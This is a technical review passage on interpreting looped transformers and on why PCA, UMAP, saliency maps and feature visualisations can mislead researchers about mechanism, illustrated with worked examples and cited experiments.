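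However, a procedure that looked up the answer in its first step and then kept it would also settle at 3. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed how easily this misleads researchers. They trained 64 small looped transformers that were all perfect on inputs of the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, some got everything right and others got everything wrong. Two common tests, skipping one repeat and comparing successive repeats, could not distinguish the models that succeeded on longer inputs from those that failed. This is because the state had usually settled by the repeats being tested, and after that another repeat changes nothing, however the model reached that state.

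Settling does not even require training. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that looped networks with random weights usually settle too if they receive the input again at every repeat. Some of their deeper untrained networks oscillated instead. (Settling is still useful to engineers. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) uses it to save computation, since repeats near a fixed point barely change the state.)

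### Orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues recorded the state for every token in a few example texts as Huginn repeated its block, then plotted the paths along the first six PCA directions. The states for many tokens settled. In a maths question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state for "3" circled in all three plots. In another prompt, the state for "wrong" kept drifting in one direction, a pattern they call a slider.

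They suggested that orbits might do the same job as the circles in networks trained on modular addition, although orbits also appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks". A slider might let the model count its repeats. When they restarted the model from different random states, the same orbits, drifts and fixed points came back. The patterns therefore depend on the text and the weights and aren't accidents of the starting state. But Geiping and colleagues did not alter an orbit to see whether the answer changed, so its function remained a guess. (PCA can also draw smooth curves from random motion.)

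Blayney and colleagues later measured how often these patterns occur by running Huginn for 128 repeats on a standard set of maths word problems. About 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. The share rose to 0.14% when they added the long instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, which tell the model to be a careful, deliberate assistant. With filler text of the same length instead, it rose only to 0.05%. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn against relying on the exact figures, but orbits were rare at every threshold they tried.

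When the problems were presented without added instructions, over 99% of them contained no orbiting or drifting token. Huginn apparently does any arithmetic on these problems without lasting orbits. It could still use brief oscillations, because one that soon dies away would count as settling here.

### Cycles inside the block

A path can also look circular because of how often the researcher records the state. Suppose a block has two layers, one that halves a number and one that adds 3. Starting from 10, the state goes 5, 8, 4, 7, 3.5, 6.5 and ends up alternating between 3 and 6. A researcher who records it after every layer sees a cycle, but one who records it only at the end of each repeat sees it settle at 6.

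Blayney and colleagues proved that whenever the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it reaches a fixed point of its own. They then examined four looped language models. Three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops) settled quickly, with each layer returning to nearly the same state at every repeat. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

The cycle does reflect a division of labour between layers. As the states settle, the attention patterns settle too, and each layer keeps doing the same kind of work at every repeat. In three of the models, but not in Huginn, one pass through the block resembled one pass through an ordinary transformer, at least in how widely each layer spread its attention. These results describe the kind of work each layer does but don't identify an algorithm.

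Drift can make predictions worse when a model runs for more repeats than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae that carried over different amounts of the state from one repeat to the next. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, predictions stayed just as good during the extra repeats, but with a factor of 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

### Removing an oscillation near the solution

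In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested what an oscillation does by changing it. They used two small looped models that solve Sudoku puzzles, FPRM and HRM. As FPRM approaches a solution, its state jumps back and forth between two sides of it, while HRM's state spirals in.

For each puzzle, they first used a numerical solver to find the fixed point that gives the correct solution. As in the fixed-point analysis of recurrent networks, they approximated the block near this point by a matrix, which they used to split the remaining distance to the solution into the slowest oscillating component, $u$, and everything else, $e$:

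$$u_{t+1} = Su_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = Ae_t + Bu_t.$$

The matrices $S$ and $A$ govern how each part changes by itself, while $B$ describes how the oscillation $u$ affects the rest of the state, $e$. Nothing affects $u$ in return. If $u$ fades more slowly than $e$ would alone, it keeps disturbing $e$, and the whole state takes longer to settle.

A system with one number for each part shows how large the delay can be. Let $S = -0.9$, $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1.4$, and start both $u$ and $e$ at 1. The table gives the number of steps until $e$ stays within 0.01 of zero:

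| Starting size of the oscillation | Steps to settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| ½ | 38 |
| 0 | 7 |

Halving the oscillation saves little because what remains fades just as slowly.

Park and Rusch made the same three changes in the real models. They waited until the state was close to the solution, multiplied $u$ by 1, ½ or 0, left $e$ unchanged, and let the unmodified model continue. They had already used the matrices to predict how $e$ would respond and how much sooner it would settle, without fitting anything to the later run. The measurements matched the predictions closely in both models. Removing the effect of the oscillation cut the settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. In FPRM, removing it also left the answer unchanged.

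It would be easy to conclude that the oscillation is useless. To check, Park and Rusch ran another experiment on FPRM, in which they halved the back-and-forth part of every update from a chosen moment onwards:

| What they suppressed | Change in share of puzzles solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation, before the answer had stabilised | −5.9 points | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Another direction, equally strongly, before the answer had stabilised | −1.1 points | −2.8 to 0.0 |
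| Oscillation, after the answer had stabilised | 0.0 points | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The same kind of motion can therefore contribute to the computation early on and slow it down later. A plot would show the state jumping back and forth in both periods, but it wouldn't show this difference. The evidence for the early role is weaker than for the late one, because the interval is wide and overlaps with the control's. Park and Rusch also had to estimate the early oscillation from recent updates instead of from the matrix at the solution, so the early and late oscillations may not be exactly the same component.

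They then built a model, QRR, designed so that each token's state can rotate in a certain way without affecting the answer. QRR solved 97.9% of the Sudoku puzzles, and its state keeps rotating after everything that affects the answer has settled. Someone who saw only the state's path might well look for a purpose in this rotation.

### How far each repeat gets

Tasks with known intermediate answers can show more directly what a repeat accomplishes. Zhang and colleagues gave looped transformers a list of reorderings of four objects and asked for the combined result after each one. The models that learned the task worked through the list from the start, and each repeat extended the run of correct answers by a fixed number of positions.

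That number depended on how many repeats per position the model was trained with. Models trained with two repeats per position advanced 0.51 positions per repeat, those with one repeat per position advanced 1.00, and those with one repeat for every four positions advanced 4.00. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the speed by replacing the state at one position and tracking the resulting errors, which spread through the list at the same rate.

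*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studied a task called permutation traversal. The prompt gives a shuffled list of the links in a ring of 16 numbered points, and the model must say where a walk of up to 15 hops ends. Training never rewarded the model for identifying the points in between.

They trained probes to read each of those points from the state. In a model that repeats four layers eight times, the points of an eight-hop walk became readable one after another, at roughly one hop per repeat. A model that repeats eight layers four times fitted several hops into each repeat. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer, trained at a learning rate that let it succeed, the probes could usually read almost nothing from the first 25 layers, and then the whole walk became readable within a few layers.

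In one exception, a model with 16 repeats reached the right answer although hops two to seven never became readable. It may have stored them in a form the probes could not detect, or used another method.

To test whether the model uses what the probes read, Sesodia and colleagues copied in the state from a second prompt with the same ring but a different starting point. In two of three networks, copying the state after the second repeat made the model always give the second prompt's answer. In the third, copying did not do this until the sixth repeat. The copied state controls the answer, but it might contain the second prompt's starting point or even its finished answer, as well as the current position.

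A harder test used a second prompt with the same starting point but a different ring. If the state held only the current position, the model should follow the first few hops on one ring and the rest on the other. This happened more often than chance in only one of five networks, and in that network at most 19% of the time. There is therefore much better evidence that intermediate positions become readable in order than that each repeat simply reads the current position and advances it.

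It is also unclear whether general language models work this way. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes mixed evidence for a literal chain of reasoning steps inside looped language models. Sesodia and colleagues point out that Huginn was trained with a varying number of repeats, and on text that rarely has one correct intermediate step.

### Steering a repeat

The block uses the same weights at every repeat but acts on a changing state, so it may do different things at different times. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, saw signs of this in a similar task, where a single model advanced mainly one step per repeat on some walks and mainly two on others.

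They then tried to choose the step size. They took a model that had finished a walk, froze its weights, and trained small linear maps to adjust the state before one more repeat. Each map handled every token separately, so only the frozen block could look up the next link. Without a map, the extra repeat moved one step ahead 48.2% of the time. One map raised this to 99.6%, and another made the same block move two steps ahead 98.2% of the time.

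To find out how the adjusted state has this effect, Wu, Hu and Zhang swapped attention patterns between one-step and two-step runs while leaving the information available to attention unchanged. With the two-step pattern, one-step runs gave the two-step answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. The opposite swap raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The path had suggested that step size varies, but only the interventions showed that the incoming state can select it, largely by changing where the model attends. Wu, Hu and Zhang had picked the three models in this test because these already seemed to use both step sizes.

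The maps probably select among abilities the block already has. In models trained to move one step per repeat, a map could produce single steps every time but double steps only 13.2% of the time. In models trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. Control also weakened when a map was reapplied. Applying the one-step map twice gave the right point 93.6% of the time, but applying it three times did so only 56.3% of the time.

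## Whether pictures of internal activity show mechanism

Researchers discovered the orbits in looped models using PCA plots, but the shape of such a plot depends on the method as well as the network. PCA produces smooth curves with clear turning points even when the path is completely random.

### Smooth curves from random steps

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a new random direction.

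In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Suppose we record a random walk of 1,000 steps only at its start, middle and end. The two halves are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the three points form a triangle with a nearly right angle at the middle point. PCA's first direction runs along the triangle's long side, and its second runs along the height. On the plot, the path turns at the middle point and ends level with its start, although nothing special happened halfway through the walk.

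The same thing happens if we record every step. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is about $\min(s,t)$, because only the steps they share contribute to it. PCA depends only on these products, so almost every long walk gives the same picture.

To find that picture, we need the patterns over time that the table of products merely rescales. It is easier to use the table's inverse, which doubles each value in a sequence and subtracts the values on either side. For a cosine wave,

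$$2\cos(\theta t) - \cos(\theta(t-1)) - \cos(\theta(t+1)) = 2(1-\cos\theta)\cos(\theta t),$$

so the result is the same wave at a different size. Ignoring small effects at the ends of the walk, the position along component $k$ of an $n$-step walk follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, with a variance proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\cos(\pi k/n))} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second reverses direction once, halfway through the walk, and the third reverses after one third and two thirds of it. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

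Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first component accounts for 61% and the second for 15%, so a two-dimensional plot captures about 76%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these predictions.

Random walks undermine an earlier reading of PCA plots. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) applied PCA to the weights of image classifiers over training. They found that two directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation, and concluded that training paths are very low-dimensional. But the top two PCA directions also capture 76% of the variation in a random walk that moves through every available dimension. Li and colleagues also found that randomly chosen directions captured almost none of the movement.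 The same is true of a random walk in $d$ dimensions, because a direction chosen in advance captures only about $1/d$ of its variance.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and got plots that looked almost identical to those of a random walk. But the first principal component carried more variance than it would in a random walk, particularly late in training, which suggests that the weights drifted in a consistent direction. This excess variance is the informative part of the plot, and finding it requires knowing what a random walk would look like.

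Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from brains. Shinn showed that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that merely vary smoothly in time or space, as Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. PCA could do the same with activations that change gradually from layer to layer. Dyer and Kording also cite a report that jPCA, a method for finding rotations, can find them where none exist.

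### A turning point with independent support

A turning point in a PCA plot can still be real. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on in-context linear regression. The hidden regression weights that the model had to infer came from a short list in some runs, and from a list with up to 32,768 entries or an unlimited one in others.

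A model can memorise the list and work out which entry fits the prompt, or it can use ridge regression, which works for any hidden weights. Suppose there is one hidden weight, the list contains only 2 and 5, and the prompt gives a single noisy pair, (1, 3). The memorising method estimates the weight as almost exactly 2, because 2 fits the pair much better than 5. Ridge regression shrinks the exact fit, 3, slightly towards zero, which gives 2.67 at the noise level Carroll and colleagues used.

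They recorded each network's predictions on 512 fixed prompts at about 2,200 checkpoints and applied PCA to all the runs together. They then marked on the plot where a perfect version of each method would lie. With very short lists, the predictions moved directly towards the memorising method. With 16 to 128 entries, they first approached ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

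Carroll and colleagues knew that PCA can create turning points, and they treat the ones they found as meaningful only because a separate measurement matches them. They tested the networks on prompts whose hidden weights were not on the list, which ridge regression handles well and the memorising method does not. The loss on these prompts was lowest at about step 9,200 for the list of 64 and step 14,700 for the list of 128, and the turning points came at the same times. Calculating this loss does not involve PCA, so there is no reason to expect a PCA artefact to shift with it from run to run.

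The plot's two components capture only 27.5% of the variation, so two networks that appear close together may behave quite differently. The curves also differed noticeably depending on whether the checkpoints were evenly spaced or concentrated early in training.

The evidence is also about predictions, so it cannot show whether a network solves ridge regression directly or in many small steps. Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In support of this, the estimated local learning coefficient of the memorising solution rises with the length of the list and overtakes that of ridge regression at around the length where the detours begin. But the underlying theory also implies that every network with a finite list should eventually leave ridge regression, and those with long lists never did.

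### A map of a language model's tokens

PCA can only show data from a particular angle. UMAP, a method biologists often use to map cells by their gene activity, is designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours, even if that bends or stretches the data. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) applied UMAP to a small language model with two layers and 16 attention heads in *Embryology of a Language Model*.

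Each point on their map is a token in its context, described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each head. To calculate them, the researchers make small random changes to a head's weights and compare the effect on the average loss $L$ with the effect on the loss for that token, $\ell$. Roughly,

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta L,\; \ell - L),$$

where $\Delta L$ is the rise in the average loss when only that head changes. If the changes that harm the model in general do extra harm to this token, $\chi$ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

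The map of 260,000 tokens was long and thin, and Wang and colleagues coloured the tokens by type, so they call it the "rainbow serpent". A token's position along the map's length depends mainly on whether the heads in general support or oppose that token. This one direction accounts for 95% of the variance.

In the UMAP map, tokens that continue a repeated pattern lie on one side of the body and word endings lie on the other. This separation appeared between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the model's induction heads were forming. UMAP received no information about token types or induction heads, so it is encouraging that the map reflects a mechanism researchers had already found by other means.

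The map also showed something new, a "spacing fin" sticking out from the body. It consists of spaces and similar tokens that follow other spaces, and tokens further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has some structure for counting spaces.

UMAP can produce false clusters, distort large distances and make data look evenly dense when they are not. Wang and colleagues therefore varied UMAP's number-of-neighbours setting from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and considered only what appeared at every setting. Without using UMAP, they also averaged the original susceptibilities for spaces after runs of different lengths, and found that the averages changed with the length of the run. The fin therefore reflects a real pattern in the measurements.

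A plot of the first three principal components does not show the fin. The fin's tokens form a dense cluster inside the body, apparently because the differences that set them apart lie in later components, which each carry less than 0.4% of the variance. A structure that is missing from one projection may therefore still exist.

Maps from four random seeds had much the same overall shape, and all of them had a fin, but the fin's tokens separated from the main body during training in only two of the runs. Someone who had watched only the first run might have described this separation as a normal stage of development.

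It is still unclear whether the model counts spaces. Another space may be easier to predict as a run gets longer, so the heads could be responding to predictability instead. The map cannot distinguish these explanations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the structure works.

### Features that a plot leaves out

A plot can also omit half of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for new lists.

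*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer before the output, where the answers to both questions are available and only need to be read off. The answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance there, and the answer to the hard one about 5%. A PCA plot showed two distinct clusters, one for each answer to the easy question. Each cluster contained a mix of both answers to the hard question, so the network seemed to be answering only the easy question.

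Variance is a poor measure of importance because later layers can amplify a weak signal. Suppose the easy answer moves the activity three units in either direction along one axis, and the hard answer moves it one unit in either direction along another, so the variances are 9 and 1. The output layer can give both answers equal influence on the output by making the second axis's weight three times as large.

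An intervention confirmed that the network used its representations of both the easy and the hard answers. For each question, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference in average activity between the two answers, then added or subtracted it. They could reverse every answer to either question without affecting answers to the other. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change, as expected if they account for less of the variance in activity.

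Simplifying the network caused the same error as looking at the plot. With only its first two principal components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard one. Another mapping method, t-SNE, which also tries to preserve neighbours, did somewhat better than PCA when there was one easy question, but it too hid the hard question when there were enough easy ones.

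Easy features account for more variance than hard ones partly because networks learn them first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features can also be computed in more ways, which spreads their representations over more directions. Even among equally difficult features, those that were rare in the training data accounted for less variance.

These tendencies have exceptions. In one experiment, a common type of image classifier represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it had learned colour first. Researchers therefore can't correct a plot by assuming that the faint features are the difficult ones.

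The most extreme case Lampinen and colleagues discuss is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A simple version starts with a secret odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a 0 or 1, we add a small even number and a multiple of 101:

- 1 can become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714.
- 0 can become 0 + 4 + 505 = 509.

To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The sum of 714 and 509 is 1,223, which leaves 11 and so decrypts to 1. This is the exclusive-or of the original values. Their product is 363,426, which leaves 28 and decrypts to 0, the result of "and". With these two operations and a constant 1, one can build any logic circuit. (Practical schemes need much larger numbers and a way to stop the small additions from growing too large.)

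An encrypted computation contains every intermediate step of the original algorithm, but a plot of the encrypted numbers would show no trace of the algorithm. Lampinen and colleagues present this as a worst case and note that encrypted computation is usually too slow to be practical, which may help explain why networks tend to represent things more simply.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

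Researchers have tested saliency maps more systematically than plots of internal paths. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. If it highlights the bird in a photograph that the network has labelled "bird", the map looks like a convincing explanation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. The weights store what the network has learned, so randomising them should change the map. The researchers randomised the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output backwards. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

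According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. Such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which can outline a bird without being trained to recognize birds.

The function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows how this can happen. One kind of map shows the output's sensitivity to each input, $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes whenever the weights do. Another kind multiplies each sensitivity by its input, giving $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their products are zero whatever the weights are. The digit's shape therefore shows up even if the network has learned nothing about digits.

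*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that the shape of a 3 was still visible in the saliency map of a network trained on shuffled labels. With another method, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The paper proposes modified versions of both methods that remove much of this structure.

Later studies refined these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that those that leave the network's gradients unmodified all respond to randomised weights. It also suggests that random weights may make the gradients noisier, so a map could change because of the noise, whether or not the original was accurate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects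 in images.

The tests are better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of an image transformer, found that its maps changed greatly, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass the test, because new weights would give a new pattern.

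### Images made to excite one unit

Feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to by starting with random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the unit's activation. If the resulting image is full of dog faces, researchers may conclude that the unit detects dogs.

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that this conclusion can be wrong. They built circuits that distinguish natural photographs from the artificial images that the method generates. The chosen unit behaved normally on photographs, but on artificial images the circuit made it respond to a pattern unrelated to its usual function, and the visualisation showed that pattern.

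Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks, which contain no such deliberate trick, also process these images very differently from photographs. This suggests testing a visualisation by comparing the activity it causes in earlier layers with the activity caused there by natural images that excite the same unit. If the two differ greatly, the visualisation is weak evidence of how the network handles natural images. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that visualisation can reliably reveal how a unit behaves only under strong assumptions about the function the unit computes.

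### Turning a picture into evidence

Pictures are still one of the best ways to find something worth testing. PCA found a direction that separated the two methods without using any information about ridge regression, and Wang and colleagues noticed the spacing fin only because they had drawn the map. Some pictures are easier to test than others. Each arrow in an automaton diagram, for example, is a prediction about which state will follow a given symbol.

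Before treating a picture as evidence about mechanism, researchers can make several checks:

- **Compare it with a null model.** This means making the same picture from data that lack the proposed mechanism, such as a random walk or a network with random weights. The null model should share the obvious properties of the real data. For a whole training run, a walk with steps of constant size may be a poor comparison, because updates usually shrink. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein got a much closer match to a simple linear model by shrinking the steps of the walk at the same rate.
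- **Repeat it with other seeds.** Researchers should check each feature separately, since the overall shape may recur when a detail, such as the fin's separation from the body, does not.
- **Change the projection.** Later principal components, different UMAP settings and different checkpoints can all alter the picture. If two points look close together, researchers can measure the distance between them in the original space.
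- **Make a prediction that could fail.** The disc in modular-addition networks was informative because the Clock algorithm predicted a circle instead. For the spacing fin, one could write passages in which a long run of spaces makes a word more likely than another space. If the heads respond only to predictability, the last spaces in these runs should no longer lie at the fin's edge.
- **Intervene on what the picture seems to show.** To test for a space counter, researchers would first have to find activations that encode the length of the run. They could then replace the activations after five spaces with those after fifty and see whether the model's next prediction changes accordingly. They cannot simply move a point on the map, because susceptibilities are measurements of how the loss responds to changed weights, and the model does not use them when it processes text.

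A successful intervention would show that the model uses the quantity, but the picture could still omit other important quantities. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favour high-variance features. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, making the first look like the only cause. In their two-question network, someone who tested only the easy feature would have found one real mechanism and missed the other. They could have noticed the gap because the network's answers to the hard question would have remained unexplained. Researchers therefore also need to check how much of the network's behaviour their explanation covers.
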